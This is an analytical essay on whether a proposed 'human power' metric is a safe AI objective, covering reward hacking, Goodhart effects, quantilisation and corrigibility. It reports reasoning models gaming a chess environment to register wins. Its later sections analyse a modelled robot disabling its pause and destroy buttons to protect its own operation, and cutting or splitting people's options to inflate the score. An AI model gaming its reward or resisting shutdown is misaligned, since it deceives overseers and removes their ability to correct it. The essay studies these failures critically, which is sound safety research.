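Compactness is too weak a condition to guarantee harm. Neth describes a world with two attributes, happiness and beauty, whose sum is true utility. The proxy counts only happiness, and neither attribute can fall below zero. The optimiser ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at zero. If both attributes start at 3, true utility falls from 6 to about 4.25. If both start at 2, compactness still holds, but true utility rises from 4 to about 4.25 because beauty can lose only 2 while happiness gains about 2.25.

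The second theorem's compactness assumption is too strong because it rules out any utility function with a lower limit, and proxies can clearly fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. This objection matters for human power in particular because a person can't have less than no ability to bring things about. If true utility simply is human power, it has a lower limit, and the theorem doesn't apply.

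Neth replaces compactness with two conditions that are easier to judge. Minimal Balance holds if, in every best possible state of the world, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. Together with the first theorem, it implies that maximising the proxy never leads to the best outcome. Actual Balance, which is more demanding, holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible world with that attribute at its floor would be worse than today's. In that case, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if the robot had done nothing.

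For a power metric, this turns a mathematical question into one people can debate: could any number of reachable goals make up for a world in which nobody understands their options at all? Someone who answers no accepts Actual Balance for understanding and, by Neth's argument, should expect the metric to do harm eventually if the theorem's other assumptions hold, while someone who answers yes can reject that conclusion. Neth also stresses that these results concern the long run. They give no rate, so they don't rule out a long period in which the proxy does good.

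Much of the argument also depends on the measure being fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a human who keeps replacing the proxy can steer the robot to the best possible state. At each step, the new proxy covers the attributes where a unit of resources matters most and least to people, while the robot holds the others constant. Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and how much each one matters, and if they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. Stopping the robot when things get worse would be simpler, but people might not notice the decline in time or know what caused it, and the robot might not let them switch it off.

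### When can a proxy never mislead?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study where optimisation ends. A stricter approach is to ask whether it could go wrong at any point along the way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions, one for the proxy and one for what people truly want. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total rewards of a policy π under each. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

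J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, the two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because it never ranks a worse policy above a better one, though it sometimes scores them equally. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

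This robot has only eight policies, since it either cleans each room or doesn't. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, some useful unhackable proxy exists. But if the robot can also choose any probability for each action, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same score or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does.

The reason is easy to see for policies that can toss a coin at the start and stick to the outcome. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree on the best and worst policies, but another policy scores 70% of the way from worst to best on the proxy and only 60% on the true reward. A lottery with a 65% chance of following the best policy and a 35% chance of following the worst scores 65% on both, so it ranks below that policy on the proxy and above it on the true reward. Whenever the two measures disagree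 about how far up the scale a policy lies, some lottery produces a reversal like this. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that can't remember a coin toss, and show that considering only policies close to the proxy's optimum doesn't avoid the problem.

A power metric that gives each state a fixed score would have to rank every available policy exactly as actual power does, and a close match would not be enough. The theorem doesn't directly apply to Heitzig and Potham's metric, because the proof requires the scores to stay fixed. In their metric, a person's power in a given state depends on what the robot will do next, so the scores change when the robot changes its policy.

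Critics don't need the theorem here, because a metric is hackable if it ranks even one pair of behaviours in the wrong order. If the metric's goal set omits leaving, it ranks the robot that unlocks the workshop but bolts the front door above one that touches neither door. Anyone who cares more about being able to leave than about using the workshop would rank them the other way round.

Skalse and colleagues warn that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking, and that their definition also counts reversals that hardly matter. For example, it would count a policy that solves climate change but scores badly on washing dishes, even though a dishwashing robot is unlikely to find that policy.

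*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more forgiving test for reward hacking. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a version of this test to prove that, under its assumptions, the rewards it repairs are not hackable. For human power, the base policy could be whatever people and their tools already do. A metric could then be wrong about many policies and still pass, as long as the robot's final policy leaves people at least as powerful as before.

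### Objectives that training doesn't quite instil

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot pursues its proxy perfectly. Real systems are the product of training, and Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that this adds to the danger. They defend these premises:

- No trained system exactly satisfies its training objective. The model can't represent the ideal solution exactly, it learns from limited data, and training stops before it finds the best available settings.
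- No formal objective exactly captures what the developers want, since human preferences are vague, vary with context and often contradict one another.
- Under strong optimisation, the gap between the objective and the developers' intentions can make further optimisation harmful.
- Nobody can locate the point where harm begins in advance, because that would require a mathematical description of the true goal.
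- Optimisation pushes capable agents towards gathering resources and resisting correction, whatever their final goal.

They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on optimisation, either by stopping early or by restricting what a model can represent.

The claims about imperfect training and imperfect objectives are hard to dispute, and both apply to a power metric. Even a faultless formula would need a learned model of human behaviour, which would contain errors. The weakest claim is that strong optimisation turns harmful. Maier and colleagues take it from mathematical work on the tails of probability distributions, which describe how often very large values occur. If very large errors are rarer than very large real benefits, optimisation stays useful. As large errors become relatively more common, it first becomes useless and then harmful. The faulty plans in the earlier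 table are a simple version of this problem.

Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default because errors can grow in any of the many directions that the objective leaves unconstrained. This is a good reason for suspicion, but not a proof. The mathematical results cover particular families of distributions, and without a good enough description of the true goal, nobody can rule out large errors or show that they dominate.

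Heitzig and Potham's formula for adding up people's power also limits some of these errors. A false gain for one person can remove at most that person's penalty from the total. If someone really has one bit of power, overstating it by 20 bits therefore affects the total barely more than overstating it by 5. But the formula does not protect against a flaw in the behaviour model that inflates everyone's measured power at once.

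### Do capable systems look for the gaps?

This would matter less if AI systems rarely found the faults in their objectives. The record up to 2022 was mixed. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which researchers built flawed proxies by hand for nine settings, and optimisation led to reward hacking in five. In some cases the true reward rose along with the proxy for a while, then suddenly collapsed. Still, they wrote at the time that developers had usually avoided the problem in practice by taking some care.

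More capable systems have since provided a clearer example. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers told reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to win against a chess program. When the models predicted that they couldn't win by legal play, they often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win.

The systems in these examples were optimising task scores rather than a measure of human power. The examples show that capable systems find and use gaps in a score, so it is risky to rely on a power metric's gaps staying hidden. They don't show how many gaps such a metric has or how much damage those gaps would do.

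### Is power a sturdier proxy?

Advocates of the bolder argument for power, the one based on instrumental convergence, reply that stronger optimisation brings power and utility closer together, which is the opposite of what Goodhart's law predicts. Some even claim that power is immune to all four kinds of failure.

The reply does challenge one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumptions. In their model, every omitted attribute uses resources that the robot could spend on the proxy, but some omitted attributes help to raise the proxy. For example, a robot might have ten hours, where each hour of building creates three new options and each hour of explaining lets a person use three of them. The robot scores highest, with 15 usable options or 3.9 bits, when it spends half its time helping the person understand, even though understanding isn't part of the score.

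That protection lasts only while the robot has no faster way to get the same effect. Suppose it learns to print, in almost no time, labels that people can follow without understanding anything. It can then spend all ten hours building and give the person 30 usable options, or 4.9 bits, with no explanation. A more capable optimiser is more likely to find such a shortcut, so the protection weakens as the system improves.

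People also value some things that don't bring them power, such as the pleasure of an expensive meal eaten alone. To reject Neth's Minimal Balance, advocates of the formula would have to hold that in some best possible world, everything it omits is at its lowest level. Hardly anyone would accept that about pleasure.

Another problem with the claim of immunity is that convergence concerns actual power, not a robot's estimate of it. People with very different goals may all want to be able to do more, but none of them gains anything when a robot overestimates what they can do. The regressional example works the same way however useful real power is.

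Because power serves many goals, a measure of it may still keep doing good for longer than a guess at one person's utility function, particularly when the guess is wrong from the start. The results of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and of Neth don't show how much longer, because they describe where optimisation ends up and not how fast it gets there.

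## The case for using the measure with restraint

If raising a score helps people for a while before it starts to harm them, designers can use the score without maximising it. They can limit how strongly the system pursues it, or give the system another job and use the score only to rule out actions. Designers who take either approach accept the critics' point that the formula has gaps, but bet that a system that searches less hard is less likely to exploit those gaps.

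### How much softness helps

Heitzig and Potham's robot gives every available action a score Q, its estimate in bits of long-term human power after that action. It then picks an action at random, with

probability of an action ∝ 2^(β × Q)

The number β sets how strongly the robot maximises. At β = 0 it ignores the scores, and as β grows it comes closer to always taking the top-scoring action. In the key-and-door runs, Heitzig and Potham set β to 5, using an older notation for the same rule, so an action that scored one bit higher was 2⁵ = 32 times as likely. Because only differences between scores matter, a delay that lowers every score by the same amount leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged, so it doesn't become careless about harm in the far future.

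Suppose the robot has 1,000 ordinary actions with equal, correct scores, and one more action whose score is too high because of an error in the model. At β = 5, the robot picks the faulty action about 3% of the time if the error is 1 bit, 51% if it is 2 bits and 97% if it is 3 bits. Softness protects people from small errors but hardly at all from large ones. Adding harmless alternatives helps only slowly. With a million ordinary actions instead of 1,000, the error at which the robot picks the faulty action about half the time rises from 2 bits to 4.

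A flaw in the behaviour model that permanently overstates everyone's power by 2 bits adds the full 2 bits to Q when the inequality parameters ξ and η are both 1. If the error were 20 bits, as in the earlier example of the faulty plans, the AI would choose the overrated action almost every time. To limit that action to 1% of choices when there are 1,000 ordinary alternatives, designers would have to lower β to about 0.17. At that setting, the AI is only 12% more likely to choose an action that really gives people an extra bit than one that gives them nothing.

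A low β is also dangerous, as Heitzig and Potham acknowledge, because the robot sometimes takes actions that the metric correctly rates as harmful. Suppose that at each step the robot can either wait or take an irreversible action that scores 1 bit lower. At β = 5, it takes the irreversible action 3% of the time, which looks safe for a single decision. If the gap stays the same over 100 steps, the robot has about a 95% chance of taking that action at least once.

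The rule also depends on how the designers divide behaviour into actions. If the model lists 1,000 wordings of one misleading message, each overrated by one bit, the robot will send one of them 97% of the time, even if 1,000 ordinary actions are also available.

### Quantilisation and its guarantee

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilisation, a form of restraint with a firmer limit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. Designers start with a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as the chance that a person would take it. The system ranks these actions by score and picks at random from the top slice, say the top 1%, keeping their relative probabilities.

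The guarantee holds because the top 1% contains one hundredth of the base probability, so choosing only from that slice multiplies the probability of any action by at most 100. Something that happens once in a million times under the base therefore happens at most once in 10,000 times, however large the error in the score. If the base gives equal probability to the 1,001 actions in the earlier example, a system that picks from the top 1% takes the faulty one about 10% of the time, whether the error is 1 bit or 20. The soft rule takes it less often when the error is 1 bit and far more often when it is 3.

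This protection reduces performance, because the system can't settle on the best action even when the score is right. The table shows the trade-off when scores under the base follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 bit and the score omits an average loss of 0.01 bits. All figures are in bits, and the last column shows the worst-case gain over the base's average score.

| Slice of the base | Average score above the base | Largest average hidden loss | Guaranteed gain |
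| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of it (imitation) | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Top 10% | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Top 1% | 2.7 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.4 | 10 | −6.6 |

Each tenfold cut in the slice raises the possible loss tenfold and adds less to the score than the cut before. The best slice is somewhere between 10% and 1%, but designers could work that out only because the example gives the hidden loss. For a real power metric, they would have to estimate how much harm in ordinary behaviour the formula doesn't count.

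*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also needs a limit on hidden benefits. An average hidden loss of 0.01 bits could come from large harms and large benefits that nearly cancel, and the top-scoring slice might include the harms without the benefits. If ordinary actions can have hidden benefits of up to 1 bit, the guarantee for the top 1% weakens by a further 99 bits. If neither hidden benefits nor hidden losses are limited, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

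This is a serious problem for a power metric, because people help each other in many ways that no formula measures. A system that picks from the top 1% of caretakers' behaviour may leave out the explanations that caretakers give, for the same reason as the robot with two labelled buttons.

Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor scores:

- A car in a valley had to reach a finish line, but the score rewarded it for being far to the right.
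- A hopping robot had to move forward, but the score rewarded it for leaning forward.
- In video pinball, the score allowed the player to trap the ball between two bumpers indefinitely, which the designer didn't want.

Systems that optimised the score exploited it in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilising systems. Compared with plain imitation, picking from the top 1% gave much better hopping, but quantilisation did somewhat worse in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one where the theory offered a guarantee. The quantilising systems had to learn from recorded examples, and a narrow slice contains few of them. The top 1% of the 901 driving records is only nine records.

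*When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why adding a bonus for human-like behaviour to the score does not give the same protection. A system that maximises the combined score still tends to settle on a single action, and that action may carry an unlimited hidden loss.

### Where a trusted base would come from

Records of human behaviour are the obvious source for the base, and they would make many strange plans very unlikely. MIRI points out that they could also stop a system from handing its task to an unrestrained optimiser, provided such handovers are rare in the base. But they might not be rare in records of people who already delegate much of their work to AI systems.

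Human records also contain little about actions that people can't take. If a robot can redesign a city's transport network in a minute, there are no records of a person doing the same. Designers could restrict the robot to plans that people might have made, but it would then lose much of its advantage. They could instead have another AI system generate the base, but they would need a reason to trust that base.

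Long sequences of decisions are harder still. Suppose some harm requires ten steps in a row, each of which people take one time in 100. Under the base, the chance of all ten is 1 in 10²⁰. A system that picks from the top 1% at every step could take all ten with certainty, since each choice can multiply the probability by 100. If it instead draws one complete plan at the start, the chance is at most 1 in 10¹⁸, but the system can't change course when something unexpected happens. MIRI lists repeated games among the cases where ordinary quantilisers do badly. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions and gives an efficient way to compute the policy, but assumes a form of independence between costs. Gradual disempowerment could easily violate an assumption like that, since losing one option often makes it harder to defend the next.

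### When the error is close to ordinary behaviour

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example in which restraint works well. A system can produce three outputs:

| Output | Base probability | True quality | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The base has an average quality of 0.74. Full maximisation always picks the third output, which lowers quality to 0.4. A quantilising system that picks from the top half of the base raises average quality to 0.88, because it mostly produces the first output and rarely the third. A soft rule that weights the same base exponentially towards higher scores reaches about 0.86 at its best setting. But if the quantilising system picks from only the top 2%, it also produces only the third output.

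The faulty output in that example is rare, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a similar toy model to test two flawed scores, one of which has its error close to the base. The base has an average true reward of 0.31. Gradually relaxing the restraint raised the true reward to about 0.67 before it fell to 0.40 with one score, but with the score whose error lay nearby, the true reward fell from the start. Even a method that could make only limited changes to the system's behaviour ended with a true reward of about 0.04, while the flawed score stood at 0.87.

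Errors about human power could well be of this nearby kind. Caretakers bolt front doors every night. If the set of goals omits leaving, and bolting the door lets people achieve some included goal slightly more reliably, a system that picks from the top 1% of caretakers' behaviour could keep the door bolted all day. The guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it sets no limit on anything that people already do more than 1% of the time.

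*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that a sufficiently capable agent will cause catastrophe by maximising a proxy unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. It also proves that, however little information designers can supply, some proxy will improve on present performance if they constrain the agent's capabilities enough. This supports restraint in principle, but it doesn't show that a power metric is such a proxy. Designers would also have to find the right amount of constraint, and Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can do this in advance.

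### Power as a floor

Restraint can also mean giving the system a different main objective. Heitzig and Potham mention rules under which long-term power must not decrease, or must not fall below its starting level, and warn that such rules may leave the robot with no permissible action. Their 2026 appendix gives a more flexible version, in which the robot helps whoever it works for but may take an action only if

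expected total of future penalties ≤ today's penalty ÷ (1 − γ)

Here the penalty at any moment is 2^(−ηP), which shrinks as aggregate power P grows, and γ is the robot's discount factor. The right-hand side is what the total would be if aggregate power stayed at today's level forever.

If one person has 2 bits of power, γ is 0.99 and the other parameters are 1, today's penalty is ¼ and the limit on the total discounted penalty is 25. The rule forbids an action that permanently leaves the person with 1 bit, because the total would be 50. It allows an action that removes every choice for 15 steps and then permanently provides 3 bits, because the total would be 24.7. This flexibility is useful because a stricter rule might forbid surgery under anaesthetic.

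But the robot recalculates the limit in every new state. Once the person has no choices, today's penalty is 1 and the limit rises to 100, which equals the total penalty if they never have a choice again. The first step was justified because the person's choices would later be restored, but the rule no longer requires the robot to restore them. A robot that correctly predicted its own later behaviour would not take the first step. That prediction could be wrong, though, if its employer gave it new instructions halfway through.

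Small errors build up in the same way. Suppose each action seems to leave the person's power unchanged but actually reduces it by 0.1 bits. If the robot observes the new level after each action and treats it as the baseline, 20 such actions will remove the person's 2 bits, and the rule will have allowed every one. With a floor fixed at the starting level, the robot would detect the loss as soon as it measured it, but it might then have no way to restore the lost power and so no permissible action. Fixed baselines can also mislead, as in Krakovna and colleagues' sushi example.

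The rule has further weaknesses that don't depend on any error in the model:

- It protects the aggregate and not each person, so it would allow the earlier trade-off among three people. Heitzig and Potham's alternative formula, which scores each person's whole life first, could supply a separate floor for everyone.
- A growing population tightens the rule. If the number of people rises by 1% and everyone has equal power, each person needs about 0.014 more bits to keep the total penalty where it was.
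- The limit assumes an endless future, while Heitzig and Potham's models come to an end. With 20 steps left, a person with 2 bits could lose every choice at once, because the total would be only about 18 against a limit of 25. Counting the same number of steps on both sides would fix this.

The robot uses its own model to check whether a plan meets the floor on human power, so any error that inflates the score can also let a harmful plan pass. But with a floor, the robot searches for plans that serve its main objective rather than plans that raise the score. Suppose 100 of 1,000 plans would breach the floor and the model wrongly passes five of them. If harmful plans serve the main objective no better or worse than safe ones, the robot picks a harmful plan about 0.6% of the time. If taking away people's options makes every harmful plan serve the main objective better than any safe plan, the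 robot picks one of the five every time. A floor is therefore safest when the main task rarely conflicts with human power, although people also need it least in those cases.

If developers use the measure only to monitor a system, the system has no direct reason to raise it. But if they keep retraining the system until it scores well, they are optimising the measure themselves, though more slowly.

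### Correctability as the only target

Some researchers would drop broad human power as an objective and aim instead for corrigibility, meaning that a system lets people correct, pause or switch it off. Potham co-wrote both the power proposal and, with Max Harms, *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025), which argues for this approach. Heitzig and Potham want corrigibility to emerge from the power objective, and say that researchers usually impose it separately.

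Corrigibility emerges only in part in the model. The robot usually disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It leaves a pause button working only if pauses are unlikely or reduce people's power only a little. In one example, a person has 100 bits of power while the robot is running and 90 while it is paused, and the robot keeps the pause button only if it expects the person to press it less than about one time in 11. A system aimed only at corrigibility would have no such reason to weigh the button against people's other options.

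That target also avoids the long list of possible goals and the weighing of one person's power against another's, but it does require some measurement. A person who can press the button but misunderstands what the system is doing can't really correct it. To detect this, the system would have to estimate whether people could bring about the corrections they might want, given what they know. That estimate is a measure of power with a much smaller set of goals, and it still relies on a model of human behaviour.

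## Can cutting people's options raise the score?

Giving people fewer options can raise their computed power, and in some cases Heitzig and Potham intend this. A village may be better off with three reliable buses than with ten unreliable ones. But cuts that leave people worse off can also raise the score, and the score alone doesn't show whether a cut helped or harmed them.

### Fewer options that work more often

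Suppose ten bus routes leave a village, each to a different town, and each bus turns up half the time. With the reliability parameter ζ at 2, each town adds ½² = ¼ to the sum, so the villagers have log₂ 2.5 = 1.32 bits of power. If the robot that runs the buses cancels seven routes and makes the other three buses turn up every time, the score rises to log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what the villagers use the buses for. If a traveller is equally likely to want any of the ten towns, their chance of getting there falls from 50% to 30%. Someone going one way is therefore worse off, even though the formula scores the cut as a gain. Squaring a probability gives the chance of succeeding twice in a row, so ζ = 2 suits a traveller who also needs a bus home. That person's chance of completing the round trip rises from 25% to 30%.

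Heitzig and Potham require only that ζ be above 1. At any value below about 1.74, the ten unreliable routes would score higher than the three reliable ones. Besides the symmetry argument for 2, they note that this value simplifies a related information-theoretic formula and brings the metric close to a standard measure of entropy. None of these reasons concerns how people would trade variety against reliability, so the decision about the buses depends on a number chosen for mathematical convenience.

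Repairing all ten routes would score higher, however, at 3.32 bits, so the robot cancels routes only if it can't repair them all or if its model doesn't include the repair as a possible action. A robot with more ways to help should have less reason to cut options for the sake of reliability.

At the extreme, the robot can raise the score by deciding for people. Suppose a patient can choose among four treatments but, because the forms are confusing, gets the one they want only 45% of the time. The score is −0.30 bits. If the robot ignores the forms and always provides the same treatment, the score rises to 0. In general, imposing one outcome scores higher than offering a choice among k outcomes when people get what they want less than 1/√k of the time. This threshold is 71% for two options, 50% for four and 10% for a hundred. A clearer form would score higher than either, but again only if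 the robot is able to provide one.

### Shorter menus for people who make mistakes

People often make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. A robot that maximised channel capacity would ignore this and offer as many options as it could. Heitzig and Potham use a simple model of human error to derive the number of options at which their robot has a reason to stop.

In this model, a person looks at k options, each leading to a different goal. They choose by the same kind of soft rule as the robot, so mistakes happen. The option that achieves their goal is e^β times as likely as any particular wrong one, where β now measures how reliably the person chooses. If w stands for e^β, then:

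chance of choosing correctly = w ÷ (w + k − 1)

power = log₂ k + ζ log₂ w − ζ log₂ (w + k − 1)

Adding an option increases the first term and also increases the last, which is subtracted. The two effects balance when 1/k = ζ/(w + k − 1), and solving for k gives the best menu size:

k = (w − 1) ÷ (ζ − 1)

With ζ = 2, someone for whom w is 5 should get four options, and someone for whom w is 11 should get ten.

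| Options offered | Correct choices if w = 5 | Power if w = 5 | Correct choices if w = 11 | Power if w = 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 63% | 0.64 bits | 79% | 1.30 bits |
| 10 | 36% | 0.35 bits | 55% | 1.60 bits |

An error in the robot's model can make a loss of power look like a gain. Suppose a person's true w is 11 but the robot's model puts it at 5. The robot cuts the menu from ten options to four and computes that the person's power has risen from 0.35 to 0.64 bits. With the correct w, the same formula gives a fall from 1.60 to 1.30 bits.

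If the robot makes the opposite error and assumes w is 11 when the person's w is really 5, it offers ten options where four would be better. The calculated loss is again 0.29 bits. But an overly long menu is easier to correct, because a confused person can ignore most of it or ask for help, while a person who never sees the other six options may not know they are missing.

The formula's neutrality axiom also counts every goal alike, so all 210 ways of keeping four options out of ten get the same score. If keeping some options takes the robot slightly more time, it has a reason to drop those. They could easily include the option to complain or to change provider.

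With ζ = 2, the formula recommends a menu long enough that a person picks correctly only slightly more than half the time, however capable they are. For people to choose correctly about 90% of the time, a designer would have to set ζ to about 10. But at that setting, a bus that comes half the time would count for less than a thousandth of one that always comes, and the robot would cancel unreliable services far more readily. ζ controls both the length of menus and the cancelling of services, and there is no obvious reason why the same value should suit both.

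Teaching people to choose better can raise the score more than removing options. In the example, raising w from 5 to 11 and keeping all ten options takes the person from 0.35 to 1.60 bits, whereas removing options takes them only to 0.64. Heitzig and Potham let β vary with the situation, which gives the robot a reason to seek situations in which people choose well. But teaching takes time. If the person can't choose until it is over, and their discount factor is 0.99 per step, teaching scores higher than removing options only if it takes fewer than about 33 steps.

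### Options that people would actually use

Cutting an option can also protect people's later options. Heitzig and Potham imagine a pill that puts whoever takes it into a permanent coma. A person can attain about 100 goals while awake but only one, staying alive, in a coma. Offering the pill adds at most one goal to the 100. A robot with a discount factor of 0.99 offers the pill only if the chance that the person takes it at any step is below about one in a million.

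Few people would object to that. But the same calculation applies to choices that many people make deliberately. Suppose the option is to join a monastery, which would permanently leave the person able to achieve only 50 of their 100 goals. With the same settings, the robot offers the option only if the chance of joining is below one in 10,000 per step. If a step is a day, only people with less than about a 4% chance of joining within a year would get the option, so those who want to join could not.

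This happens because an option adds the same amount to the score however likely the person is to use it, while the expected loss from using it grows with that likelihood. An option that reduces later power therefore has the best net effect on the score when nobody wants it.

The buttons that control the robot are options of this kind, so the robot usually disables its destroy button and keeps its pause button only under certain conditions. The limit given earlier, about a one in 11 chance of a pause at each step, comes from the proof of Proposition 10 in the 2026 paper. In that proof, the person's power is 100 with the robot's help and 90 without it, and the discount factor is 0.99.

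Heitzig and Potham state the two levels in bits, but in the formulas behind the threshold they are numbers of attainable goals, explicitly so in the 2025 version. This matters because going from 100 goals to 90 loses only 0.15 bits, while losing 10 bits divides the number of goals by 1,024.

The formulas behind the threshold treat the button as adding one goal to the person's total. But by the additivity axiom, power in unrelated parts of life adds up in bits, so a free choice about pausing should roughly double the number of goals. The table applies the same calculation to both counts, with the inequality parameters set to 1.

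| Reading | Goals with no button | Goals with the button, robot running | Goals with the button, robot paused | When the robot keeps the pause button |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 and 90 goals, button adds one | 100 | 101 | 91 | Chance of a pause below about 9% |
| 100 and 90 goals, button doubles them | 100 | 200 | 180 | Always |
| 100 and 90 bits, button doubles the goals | 2¹⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰¹ | 2⁹¹ | Chance of a pause below about 0.1% |

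So the same pair of numbers can mean that people always keep the pause button or almost never do. Even in the milder cases, the robot keeps the destroy button only if it is very unlikely to be used. If the chance of a pause is 5% and the levels are 100 and 90 goals, the chance of the destroy button being used at each step must be below about one in 1,200 on the first reading, or one in 240 on the second.

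Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the robot will sometimes refuse to let people pause or destroy it. They reply that it refuses only when this increases aggregate human power as they measure it, so it is "not clear" whether these refusals "should be considered undesirable or not". That is reasonable if one already accepts the measure, but it can't help show that the measure is sound, because a robot maximising a faulty measure would also refuse only when refusing raised its score.

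The model also leaves out the main reason for having such buttons. In the model, the person has a fixed chance of pressing each one, regardless of what the robot is doing, and a pause always interrupts useful help. Real people would mostly press them because they thought the robot was making a mistake, and a pause at that moment might preserve far more power than it took away.

Even a robot that isn't hostile could wrongly disable the buttons if it underestimates how well people would manage without it. Suppose, on the first reading in the table, that people would keep 95 of their 100 goals during a pause. A robot that knows this keeps the button as long as the chance of a pause is below about one in five. A robot that thinks they would keep only 50 disables the button once the chance exceeds about one in 97. If people would pause the robot 5% of the time, the first robot keeps the button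 and the second disables it. Without any pauses, the second robot also loses its best opportunity to find out that its estimate was wrong.

In an appendix to the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume that at every step it has a small chance of becoming permanently corrupted, after which it would work to reduce human power. They suggest this to protect people from system failure, but it could also help here, because the destroy button would then have a use that it lacks in the original example.

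A simplified calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a person has 100 goals with the robot and 90 without it, the button adds one goal, and a corrupted robot would leave the person with a single goal forever. The chance of corruption is one in 1,000 per step, and the person always destroys a corrupted robot at once but also destroys a healthy one by mistake 1% of the time. The total discounted penalty (lower is better) is then about 9.9 without the button and about 1.05 with it. A robot that assumed it could never become corrupted would calculate totals of 1.00 without the button and 1.05 with it, so it would disable the button. The benefit depends on the person getting to the button first, since a robot trying to reduce human power would have a strong reason to disable it.

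### Splitting one goal into many

All these calculations take the list of goals as given. If the list describes some things in more detail than others, the robot can score well by steering people towards those described in most detail.

Suppose a canteen serves ten dishes. A diner who can order any of them has log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. The robot replaces the dishes with one soup, served in a choice of sixteen bowl colours. If the goal set lists soup in each colour of bowl as a separate goal, the diner now has 4 bits. Splitting a person's only goal into eight variants adds 3 bits, and so does splitting every goal on a long list into eight. The person gains nothing they would care about in either case.

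Economists ran into this problem decades before anyone applied it to robots. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) asked how to rank sets of options by the freedom of choice they offer, and proposed three conditions:

- Any two sets with only one option each offer the same freedom.
- Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

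They showed that anyone who accepts all three conditions must rank sets by counting the options, a principle they called naive. Tea alone and water alone offer equal freedom by the first condition, so adding coffee to both gives two equally free pairs. Swapping one option at a time shows that any two sets of the same size offer equal freedom, and by the second condition, larger sets offer more.

The axioms behind Heitzig and Potham's metric are very similar to Pattanaik and Xu's, including the one that counts every goal equally. When each goal on the list is either certain to be attainable or impossible, the metric ranks situations the same way as Pattanaik and Xu's rule. The result with the sixteen bowls therefore follows from the axioms, not from a mistake in the formula.

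Amartya Sen, whose capability approach Heitzig and Potham draw on, objected to measuring freedom by counting options. Under Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule, three options that a person finds dreadful offer as much freedom as three that she finds excellent. Sen argued that nobody can judge how much freedom a set of options offers without considering how people value those options. His argument is awkward for a power metric, which is attractive because it doesn't require knowing what a particular person values. But the robot could take Sen's point into account without knowing any individual's current wishes. General knowledge of what people have reason to value would be enough to tell soup in sixteen bowls from ten different meals.

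Heitzig and Potham accept that a separate goal set allows distortion and manipulation, because it may include many more variations of some goals than of others, or define some goals much more broadly. In appendix E.2 of the 2026 paper, they suggest removing this set. In the simplest case, each possible state of the world becomes a possible goal, so nobody has to decide which goals to include.

This takes a decision away from whoever would have written the list, but designers or a training process must still determine what counts as a separate state. Suppose the model of a building distinguishes twelve places to stand in the kitchen but treats the sitting room and the workshop as one place each. Someone in the kitchen with every door open can reach 14 places and scores 3.81 bits. If the robot locks both doors, the score falls only to 3.58 bits. If it then puts three more chairs in the kitchen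 and the model counts each as a new place, the score rises to 3.91 bits, higher than before the doors were locked.

A uniform grid, like the one in Heitzig and Potham's key-and-door experiment, would treat the rooms more evenly, but the score would then depend on floor area. Suppose a person can reach 100 squares and the robot has time to unlock either a sports hall of 400 squares or a clinic of 12. The hall adds 2.32 bits to the score and the clinic adds 0.16. The robot might still choose the clinic if its model predicts that illness would reduce the person's later power, but it has no comparable reason to unlock a chapel.

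Detail that people don't control has the opposite effect. Suppose a person can reach any of ten places with certainty, and a radio plays one of eight tunes at random. If the state records the tune, there are 80 possible states, and the person can bring about any one of them only one time in eight. Their power falls from 3.32 bits to 0.32. Turning the radio off restores it to 3.32, and letting the person choose the tune raises it to 6.32. A robot with this model would value turning off the radio as much as increasing the number of places a person can reach from one to eight.

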